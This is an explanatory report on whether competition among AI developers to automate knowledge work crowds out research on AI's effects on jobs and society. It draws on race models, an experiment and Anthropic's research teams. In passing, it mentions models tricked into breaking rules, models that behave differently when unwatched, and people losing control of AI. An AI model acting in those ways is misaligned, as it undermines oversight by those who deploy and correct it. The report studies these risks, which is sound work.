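# Does the race to automate knowledge work discourage research on AI's effects on society?

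## What the question asks

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the leading general-purpose AI models. "Developers" here means these companies, not the far more numerous firms that only buy and use the models. Developers are competing to be first to automate knowledge work, which is paid work whose main input is information and judgment, such as programming, law, accounting, analysis and research. Many people expect whoever does so first to gain a lead that keeps growing. A common worry is that each developer therefore puts everything it can into speed, leaving too little for research on how AI affects jobs, institutions and people, because that research doesn't make any developer faster.

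The start of that chain relies on three ideas from business economics. A first-mover advantage is a gain that goes to whoever enters or succeeds first and that later rivals cannot easily compete away. For example, a law firm that has spent a year adapting its files and habits to one developer's model won't readily switch, even to a slightly better one. A flywheel is a loop in which an early lead brings data, revenue or research capacity that enlarges the lead. Revenue from new customers, for instance, buys chips that the developer uses to build a better model, which draws more customers. A winner-take-most market is one in which the leader earns far more than its edge in quality would suggest. Each of these can exist without the others. Google dominates web search, for example, but was not the first search engine. The worry requires only that developers believe a lead would last, since a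 mistaken belief in a flywheel would make them hurry just as much as a correct one.

### How real the race is

AI developers openly target knowledge work. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, offers the company's most capable generally available model for "the hardest knowledge work and coding problems". Developers have a clear commercial reason to do this. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that they will probably earn more from agents that handle standard white-collar tasks than from models that help scientists, partly because the US economy spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor in research and development. That figure includes physical work, so the gap for office work alone is smaller. If Epoch is right, the most profitable product to build is also one with very wide effects on jobs.

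The clearest sign of the pace comes from a benchmark that uses real freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. A human professional had completed each one, with a median time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. AI agents, meaning models that carry out many steps on their own, got the same brief and files. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. The best score was still only 4.17% in March 2026, according to Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The model Anthropic released on November 9, 2026 scores 41.3%, according to the company's *Introducing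 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's comparison table lists 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the only rival with a score on this test.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds similar speed with a different measure. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's original chart showed the time horizon of leading models doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements and added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

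Knowledge work as a whole is still some way from being automated. The freelance benchmark leaves out projects that require dealing with other people, which is a large part of most office jobs. Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America also reported. However, METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. No developer has yet automated knowledge work, so those near the front have reason to hurry.

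Employers are in a separate race from AI developers. Tawil explains that a firm might prefer AI systems to staff because they do many tasks for less money, run around the clock, and incur no payroll taxes. The savings could be large in law, where top lawyers bill more than $1,000 an hour. Firms that hold back may lose business to "AI-first" competitors, and that pressure could speed up layoffs. Many of the effects on jobs will come from decisions by employers, such as an accounting firm that automates because a competitor did. But the accounting firm has little reason to study society at large, and it sees only its own use of AI. Developers see far more because they hold usage data, the private records of what people ask their models to do. Their choices about research therefore matter even when other firms do the hiring and firing.

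### Impact research and safety research

The question is about societal-impact research, or impact research for short, which studies what AI does to people, jobs, firms and institutions once it is in use. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites two typical examples. Demirci and colleagues found that online job posts for writing and coding work fell 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work around the launch of ChatGPT. Bastani and colleagues found that students who used GPT-4 as a crutch during math practice did worse on their own.

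Safety research is work to stop models from behaving dangerously and people from misusing them. A safety researcher might write prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Another might check whether a model that behaves well during training still behaves well when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

The difference matters because some safety research improves the developer's own product. A bank will pay more for a model that its customers can't trick into leaking account details. It won't pay more because a study shows that the same model cut demand for junior copywriters, and such a study may give legislators an argument for new rules. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since a study of how accountants use a model can help the developer's sales team, and plenty of safety work is slow and earns nothing. Still, a growing safety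 budget is weak evidence that impact research is growing too, because a developer could fund more of the first while cutting the second.

Hazra and colleagues think that people who work on AI safety concentrate on misuse and existential risk and pay too little attention to medium- and long-term effects on society. They support this view with argument, not a count of studies or dollars. They want the field to treat the future of work as a safety problem. That may be a good proposal for the field, but grouping research on social effects with safety research would make it harder to tell whether competition discourages research on social effects, since buyers reward some safety work and mostly don't reward studies of job losses.

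### Where the claim comes from

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, made the argument early and carefully in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Their definition of responsible development covers safety, security and "structural risks", or harms that come from AI's broader effect on society, such as joblessness, military conflict and threats to political institutions. They list "research into the possible social impacts" of a company's systems among the costs of responsible development.

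In their argument, each company values first place above second, and second above third, and spends on responsible development only until the next dollar would bring a greater return elsewhere. Racing raises the return on speed, so companies reach that point sooner and spend less on responsible development. When one company cuts this spending, it improves its own expected ranking and worsens the others', which gives them a reason to cut too. Armstrong and colleagues had already explored this dynamic in a formal model in 2016. The pressure exists even if the race has no end, because a company with a narrow lead would still have to keep developing quickly to stay ahead.

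The argument depends heavily on two assumptions, both of which Askell and colleagues flag. One, stated in a footnote, is that a dollar spent on responsible development adds less to speed than a dollar spent elsewhere, though it may add something. This is easy to accept for a study of job losses but less obvious for safety research, since a model that keeps failing is hard to sell and takes time to fix.

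The other assumption is that AI has a first-mover advantage. Being first can bring patents or trade secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. But latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research, enter with better information about the market, and wait until regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that the benefits of entering late often outweigh those of going first. They accept that AI may have no first-mover advantage, in which case companies would have less reason to cut corners, and they present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. People who repeat the claim today often don't mention that it depends on a first-mover advantage.

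### What "discourages" could mean

The claim that competition discourages investment in impact research could mean that developers spend less money on it, or that they spend a smaller share of their budgets on it. The amount can rise while the share falls. If a developer spent $10 million of a $1 billion budget on impact research, and two years later spent $20 million of a $4 billion budget, the amount would have doubled but the share would have halved, from 1% to 0.5%. Someone who thinks the race discourages this research and someone who thinks it encourages it could both cite those figures.

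Competition might instead change which questions researchers study. The same team, with the same salaries, could move from studying layoffs to studying how many hours AI saves a customer. A list of the team's projects would reveal this change, even if spending on the research and its share of the total stayed the same.

Or the developer might do the research and publish less of it. This is the hardest meaning to check from outside, because outsiders can't count unpublished reports. A close parallel is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. This is an example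 of a developer withholding findings from the public and citing competition as the reason, though the findings were about the pace of AI research rather than AI's effects on areas such as jobs or schools.

Whichever meaning one picks, answering the question requires comparing what firms do now with what the same firms would do under weaker competition. Year-to-year changes don't settle it. If a developer's impact budget doubles while the race tightens, it might have tripled in a less competitive market, or it might not have grown at all. Comparing actual spending with some ideal amount doesn't settle it either, because a firm can fall far short of the ideal for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Askell and colleagues are fairly explicit about the baseline. They argue that a company certain to be first would still invest in responsible development only as far as regulators, liability law and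 the market reward it. If those rewards are close to zero for impact research, firms would do very little of it even without a race, so competition could reduce it only slightly.

"Weaker competition" is more usefully defined as a wider gap between the leader and the runner-up than as monopoly. A leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade care for speed, whereas a company that could shut out all future rivals would probably lose some of its market incentive to behave well. We can't observe how the last few years would have gone with a wider gap, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence, such as what developers did as their rivals drew closer.

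There are four main views of what that comparison would show:

- The race crowds out impact research by pulling money, staff, computing power and management attention toward speed, so easing the race would bring more of it.
- Competition brings impact research forth, because developers compete for the trust of customers, governments and recruits as well as for speed, so easing the race could bring less.
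- Firms would neglect this research with or without a race, because most of the harm it might uncover falls on people other than the firm, so easing the race would change little.
- The race mainly changes what developers study and publish, so easing it would leave the sums about where they are and alter the questions, or how much the public gets to read.

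## The view that the race crowds out impact research

On this view, the race crowds out impact research because a developer has limited money, skilled staff and executive time. As Askell and colleagues argued, racing raises the return on speed, so every developer shifts resources toward it. They all end up in roughly the same position in the race, but they do less impact research. A chief executive could sincerely want the research and still cut it, reasoning that a developer that loses the race won't have much say over how AI affects workers.

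*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if every side places enormous value on arriving first, the race will "divert both time and resources from safety research". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that rapid development threatens society's chance to adapt. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) comes close to naming impact research, warning that anxiety about AI may lead companies to prefer rapid deployment over "a willingness to examine their societal impact". But nearly all the detailed work behind this view is about catastrophes, such as people losing control of an AI system, so it supports the claim about impact research only by analogy.

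### A worked example

The contest below is an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose N developers share a pool of resources R equally, and each splits its part between speed and impact research. One of them will win a prize V. A developer that spends x on speed wins with probability x/X, where X is what all of them together spend on speed. Each unit that a developer spends on impact research brings it a private return v, such as goodwill with a regulator, whoever wins the race. Its expected payoff is

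V × x/X + v × (R/N − x).

A developer keeps adding to speed until one more unit there raises its expected prize by exactly v, the return it gives up. If its rivals' spending stays the same, that extra unit raises the expected prize by V(X − x)/X². The developers are identical, so each ends up spending X/N, and solving for the total gives

X = V(N − 1)/(Nv).

If this comes to more than R, the whole pool goes to speed. With a pool of 2 and a private return of 1, the results are:

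| Developers (N) | Prize (V) | Total spent on speed (X) | Speed's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 75% |

Going from two developers to four cuts impact research from half the pool to a quarter. With only two developers, raising the prize, V, from 2 to 3 has the same effect. V represents the flywheel, so it is large if the winner also collects later years' gains and small if rivals soon catch up.

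The example also shows why a developer can't easily fix this alone. With two developers and a prize of 2, each spends 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on research, and expects a payoff of 1.5. If both halved their speed spending, each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would rise to 1.75. If only one did, its chance would drop to a third and its expected payoff to about 1.42. Both would therefore gain from a common rule that limits every competitor's speed spending at once.

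Two features of the formula give this view less support. First, the formula doesn't include R, the size of the pool. If the pool grows from 2 to 3 while the prize stays the same, two developers still spend 1 on speed and the whole increase goes to research. A race that attracts investors' money could therefore increase impact research, unless the prize grows too. Second, when v, the private return, is low, there may be no research left to crowd out. At a v of 0.5, a prize of 2 already leads two developers to put the entire original pool of 2 into speed, so raising the prize to 3 can't crowd out any more research, and lowering it back to 2 wouldn't restore any. Crowding out therefore most affects research that is moderately worthwhile for the developer.

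### What the published models add

The formal version of the argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team in the paper's model has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. The team whose skill minus care is highest builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of care, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of "enmity", from 0 if they don't mind a rival's success to 1 if they find it as bad as a disaster.

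If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a care level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the range of possible skill, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With µ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50% chance of disaster and five teams run an 80% chance. Halving the enmity brings two teams back to full care. If all the teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a care level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, so it takes very little care when a rival is close behind. With µ and e still at 1, two teams then run a 67% chance of disaster, up from 50%. This case is probably the closest to today's developers, who publish their benchmark scores, and it fits the idea that weaker competition means a wider gap between the leader and the runner-up.

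Adding teams can lower the risk rather than raise it if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, care slows a team down directly rather than by using up a budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to literal crowding out. Its firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises, as in the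 worked example.

They also find a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI and above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would suffer from the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. More money per firm always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make the outcome safer, because firms have room to spend on both speed and safety, but when there are more, it makes the outcome more dangerous.

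A year earlier, Polborn (2025) had reached a different result on the number of firms. In that model, danger requires at least two competitors, but additional ones reduce recklessness, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of activity can last. Reasonable assumptions can lead to either result, so the claim that a race is worse than no race is better supported than the claim that each new rival makes the race worse.

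In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies how much racing speeds up AI development. The paper models a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that beats human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all of them.

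| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race, but a head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

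In Gan's model, three developers move faster than under the common rule because they compete for a prize and because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the competition first closes 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between the race and the common rule. Removing it second closes only 39%, because the two effects multiply each other. The average is 65%, but it falls to 44% if a full-speed race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The competition therefore explains a large part of the developers' hurry, but how large depends on the starting scenario.

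In Gan's model, one developer's restraint doesn't achieve much. If it alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their capability share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement if the rule bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors are more hopeful because rivals in their model respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too. *Against racing to AGI* goes further and disputes that racing is in the racer's interest at all, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. Gan's figure for partial restraint is a useful middle position, but it comes from a single calibration.

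In that calibration, the 18 months and the 75% are inputs, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. We can therefore use the model to estimate how strong the contest would have to be, and how much slower takeoff would be under a common rule, if the other assumptions held. We can't use it to show that competition produces an 18-month takeoff. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the calibration fails, because no strength of contest makes racing developers settle on a share of half.

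A bigger problem with citing Gan's paper as evidence of crowding out is that safety research stays at 5% of computing power in its main results, whether or not developers race. Developers speed up by using computing power that would have gone to customers. The paper gives a reason to think that rivalry speeds up development, but it doesn't show that rivalry shrinks a research budget. When Gan raises the safety share to 25% for every developer, the racers respond by putting the other 75% into capability, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

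Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to safety controls and outside audits in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, but accepted no limit on the speed of development. In the model, the accord barely changes each developer's reason to hurry.

### How people behave in a race

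These models assume that decision-makers respond to a rival as the mathematics requires. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this by analyzing the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played a game in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

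People facing the 90% maximum and people facing the 60% maximum both chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, although the researchers had predicted that the 90% group would play Safe more often. Participants' appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference (about a third of a standard deviation).

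The opponent's last move did seem to matter. For a participant who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing their planned tests fail. The type of regression they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others overall, gives a ratio of about 1.3, which just misses statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was significant only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices.

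The experiment gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's corner-cutting, but very little to the idea that a race causes it. Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison group without one. The Unsafe option also paid better in every round whatever the opponent did, which would tempt people even without a race. The risk fell on the player alone, whereas the harms studied in impact research fall mostly on other people.

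Better evidence that racing changes how professionals work comes from biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and similar molecules that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Structures that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, which suggests that the race was responsible. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. These scientists hurried their main work, though, while a study of layoffs is outside an AI developer's main work. Dropping such a study could be easier because the developer's customers wouldn't notice.

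### From catastrophes to impact research

These results apply to impact research only if the two assumptions that Askell and colleagues flagged hold. In this case, they are that the research doesn't help a developer win and that being first is very valuable. A third necessary assumption is that the research uses scarce resources that a developer could otherwise use to move faster.

The theory depends heavily on the value of being first. In the worked example, halving the prize halves the spending on speed. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find the same dependence in a model of two firms that decide when to release a technology that might be unsafe. The stronger the first-mover advantage, the more likely both are to release too early. Without a strong one, they may wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's release. The prize doesn't have to be extreme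 to sustain a race, however. In Gan's main case, it is enough that a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time. This report later considers whether AI offers even that much of an advantage.

The assumption that impact research doesn't help a developer win also matters, even if it's only slightly wrong. Suppose that in the worked example, a unit of impact research improved a developer's chance of winning by a fifth as much as a unit of speed, perhaps because the findings helped it sell to cautious employers. With two developers and a prize of 2, speed's share of the pool would fall from 50% to 25%. The one-fifth figure is invented, and it's probably too high for a study of layoffs, though it may not be for a study of how accountants use the product.

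The analogy also has a weakness that none of these three assumptions covers. In the models of catastrophe, a developer that skimps on safety risks its own winnings, and that risk is the main restraint on the race. In Han and colleagues' model, developers' behavior depends heavily on the size of that risk. Suppose that careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and that the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way. If carelessness carries more than about a 78% chance of disaster for the winner, developers learn to be careful without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, they become careless, though all would do better by being careful. Below 33%, they do better as a group by being careless.

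A developer that never studies layoffs runs almost no risk of losing its winnings as a result. Skipping this research therefore falls at the bottom of that range, where the racers have no shared interest in stopping each other. The people who lose their jobs aren't players in the model. Since nothing in the race discourages a developer from dropping the research, it should be among the first things to go, as the crowding-out view predicts. But a developer with so little at stake may never have done much of it, which is the starting point of the view that firms would neglect this research anyway.

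### Which resource is scarce

Computing power is the most obvious resource that the race could take from impact research, because Gan and others treat it as the main thing developers lack. A shortage could limit safety research, since some safety experiments require training models, but it is unlikely to limit impact research much. Researchers needed records of job posts to find that online posts for writing and coding had fallen, and they needed students to find that students leaned too heavily on GPT-4. Even a study that uses a model to sort a large sample of conversations takes very little computing power compared with training the next model.

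Competition for money is also a weak explanation for crowding out. An impact research team of 50 people at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 0.5% of a $10 billion budget. Closing the team would hardly make the developer faster, so the race gives it little reason to do so. The race also brings in money. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI as a winner-take-most contest and estimates that firms invest about 50% more than the efficient amount. Much of that money goes into specialized hardware, and some of it is borrowed, so a developer can't freely spend it on economists. If the boom ended badly, research that earns nothing would be easy to cut. But the bust would be the cause of those cuts, and they would follow years of growth in the pool of money.

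Management attention is more plausible as the scarce resource. Investors can't give a chief executive more hours in the day, so the fixed pool in the worked example describes attention better than money. OpenAI's recent history suggests that its leaders also see attention as limited. The company declared a "code red" in December 2025 as Google's Gemini models gained on it. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, called this "a way of forcing company focus" and found it refreshing for a company that was doing "a bazillion things". In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that Anthropic's rise was a "wake-up call" and that the company couldn't let itself be "distracted by side quests". According to Quartz, two of its top executives were already identifying lower-priority work. Gizmodo quotes Simo as adding that OpenAI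 had to "nail productivity", particularly for businesses. That goal is the one driving the race to automate knowledge work, and a manager who heard her speech would probably hesitate to propose a two-year study of unemployment.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Simo was talking about a product strategy that had spread too widely, and none of these remarks concern impact research. The company also didn't give up every distraction. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) noted that Simo announced in early April that OpenAI was buying a talk show, so its leaders could also find time for a study of jobs if they wanted one. Lightcap also expected the code red to end. If impact research is neglected because attention is scarce, it should suffer most in the months after a scare like this and recover later, whereas neglect caused by the race as a whole would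 last as long as the race.

Only some specialist staff are scarce. Product teams don't compete very hard for labor economists, so a developer can hire them from universities. The harder people to get are probably the engineers who know how to pull a sample out of the company's systems and remove personal details from it, because they could be improving a coding product instead. Impact research needs only a few of these engineers, but it needs them at particular times, and a manager under pressure can refuse to lend them without cutting the research budget. The study would then arrive a year late, but an outsider who looked at spending or headcount would see no change.

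Usage data are different again, because studying them doesn't use them up. A developer can analyze the same conversations for its sales team and for a paper on jobs. If researchers can't get the data, someone has refused them access, perhaps to protect privacy or to keep a rival from learning which customers are worth pursuing. Permission to publish is similar, since it takes lawyers and executives some hours, but the main concern is what readers might do with the findings. Competition can add to that concern, as when Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping its rivals. A developer that refuses access or permission for this reason is responding to the race, but strictly speaking the race isn't crowding out research, because the developer isn't short of resources and a larger budget wouldn't change its decision.

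Slowing the race would not necessarily lead to more impact research. It does in the worked example because resources there have only two uses, so whatever developers don't spend on speed goes to impact research. Real developers can also use those resources to serve customers. In Gan's model, a common rule moves computing power from capability research to serving customers. Executives might shift their time in the same way. If they no longer had to release the next model by spring, they could spend the spare hours selling the current one.

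## The view that competition brings impact research forth

People who hold this view think impact research helps a developer a good deal in competing with its rivals, while the crowding-out view assumes it helps little. The research could win a developer the trust of customers, a hearing from lawmakers and talented recruits. It also shows which tasks people hand over to AI, and so where to sell more of it.

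A change to the earlier worked example makes the claim more precise. There, each unit of research brought a fixed return, whatever the rivals did. Suppose instead that developers also compete for a second prize, T, which goes to the one that earns the most trust. A developer that spends y on research wins it with probability y/Y, where Y is what all of them together spend on research. Its expected payoff is

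V × x/X + T × y/Y,

where x and y add up to its share of the pool. If the N developers are identical, an extra unit brings V(N − 1)/(N²x) when spent on speed and T(N − 1)/(N²y) when spent on research. The two are equal when x/y = V/T, so research gets T/(V + T) of the pool. With a V of 2 and a T of 1, that is a third, whether there are two developers or four. In the earlier version, going from two developers to four cut research from half the pool to a quarter. A lone developer would win both prizes with a token effort, so in this version research depends on having rivals. A bigger prize for speed still hurts, since raising V to 3 cuts research's share to a quarter. The view therefore needs T to be fairly large compared with V, and it needs impact research to be the thing that wins T.

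### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has made this kind of argument about safety. Its values, listed in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, include "Ignite a race to the top on safety", in which developers must compete to build the safest and most secure systems. The company adds that "the market agrees". Its president, Daniela Amodei, gave the commercial reasoning in *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*: "No one says, 'We want a less safe product.'"

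Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It hoped that other developers would introduce similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have done so. Anthropic also points to new rules in California, New York and the European Union that draw on the same principles.

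Other parts of the plan failed, by Anthropic's own account. The company had hoped that evidence of a model's dangerous abilities would persuade governments and other developers to act. But the test results were ambiguous, and the US government put competitiveness first. Anthropic also concluded that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI worries that other developers will use this change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, in which case imitation would lower standards instead of raising them.

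All of this concerns safety frameworks, which a rival can copy fairly cheaply. A standing research program on AI's effects on jobs and institutions costs more and is harder to imitate. Whether the race to the top extends to such research depends on what Anthropic has done and whether anyone has followed.

### Anthropic as the main example

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how AI affects people, individually and collectively. Its head, Deep Ganguli, says in The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* that the team tells the truth because it is right, because the public deserves to know, and because "this is what builds us trust with the public, with policymakers". The last reason is the competition argument, since trust can help a company compete. But the same article describes Ganguli's job as finding "inconvenient truths" that tech companies have incentives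 not to publicize, so they evidently have reasons both to publish such research and to withhold it.

The team studies usage with Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in a 2024 paper of the same name. An AI model summarizes conversations, leaving out personal details, and groups similar ones so researchers can see patterns without reading people's chats. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write text meant to game search engines. The conversations broke the company's rules only when taken together, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Usage research improved a safeguard in this case, though catching spammers on a free service also saves the company money.

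A separate economics team produces the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI tools around the world and across sectors of the economy. According to Anthropic's *Economics*, the purpose is "reliable data to guide policy", and the team also funds outside research.

In March 2026 the company brought both teams into the Anthropic Institute, along with the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Anthropic says the Institute's goal is to "tell the world what we're learning" as the company builds its models, and to work with outsiders on the risks. The Institute also promises to engage with workers who face displacement and to let what it hears influence its research and the company's decisions. Its four research areas are jobs and the economy, threats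 and resilience, how AI systems behave in real-world use, and AI's role in developing more AI.

The merger makes the Institute a poor measure of impact research as this report defines it. The Frontier Red Team does safety research, as does anyone at the Institute who studies how to keep control of self-improving systems. The Institute could therefore double in size without adding any studies of jobs.

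The findings also may not change anything. A summary of Decoder's *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025), a podcast episode from The Verge, describes the Societal Impacts team as struggling to make its research directly influence Anthropic's products. The Institute may be partly a response to this problem. The job of Zoë Hitzig, one of its founding hires, is to connect the economics work to how the company trains its models.

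### Trust among customers and the public

There is decent evidence that a reputation for care attracts business customers. In the Fortune profile *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "synergies" between safety work and what companies want to buy. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Anthropic's model was more secure. However, Kahn attributes most of Anthropic's success with businesses to better performance on tasks such as coding.

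These customers were buying security, though, which is a product of safety research. Salesforce's customers valued Anthropic's safety work, but its chief executive, Marc Benioff, clashed with Anthropic over Amodei's warnings that AI would destroy jobs. One clash doesn't prove a pattern, but it fits the earlier point that business buyers have little reason to pay for studies of layoffs.

The general public is a more natural audience for impact research, and Anthropic is appealing to it. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the company invites people to send in their hardest questions about AI and promises to report publicly what it does about them. It also cites surveys of 52,000 Americans and of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. An advertising campaign launched the same month included a commercial that opens with a burning house and people asking whether they can trust AI.

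An interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing". If Anthropic does its impact research as marketing, to look better than OpenAI, then competition is producing that research, as this view predicts.

However, developers improve their reputations through research that people can see. A survey of hopes and fears about AI makes good publicity within weeks, while a five-year study that follows laid-off accountants may not, even if it would teach legislators more. Candor may not win the public over either. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety-first positioning has reassured corporate buyers, but suggests that Amodei's constant talk of AI's dangers may be part of the industry's trust problem. The public might blame a developer for the bad news it publishes about jobs, but not a quieter rival that sells much the same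 product.

### Influence with lawmakers, and the contest for economists

Lawmakers don't know what AI is doing to jobs, and independent economists can't tell them with much confidence. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that hundreds of economists admit how little they know. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organization focused on AI and workers, says lawmakers are reluctant to act without more data. AI developers hold some of that data. A developer that shares it and has a respected economist explain it has a good chance of being heard, and perhaps of influencing the rules.

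Kinder's remarks come from *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), a Washington Post report on the competition to hire them. Google hired Alex Imas from the University of Chicago. Anthropic hired Chad Jones from Stanford and Anton Korinek from the University of Virginia. It had announced Korinek in March as a founding hire of the Institute. All three had published work on the potential economic benefits of highly advanced AI, and all are on leave from their universities.

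The companies say they want to inform the public. A Google spokesperson said that better evidence would let decision makers "respond to what's actually happening". Clark said that Anthropic's work produces "better data for the world" even when the findings are bad for AI. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, wrote that his team publishes quickly so that leaders in government and business get its findings "while the window for making decisions is still open". Korinek's task is to study how AI could reshape economic activity.

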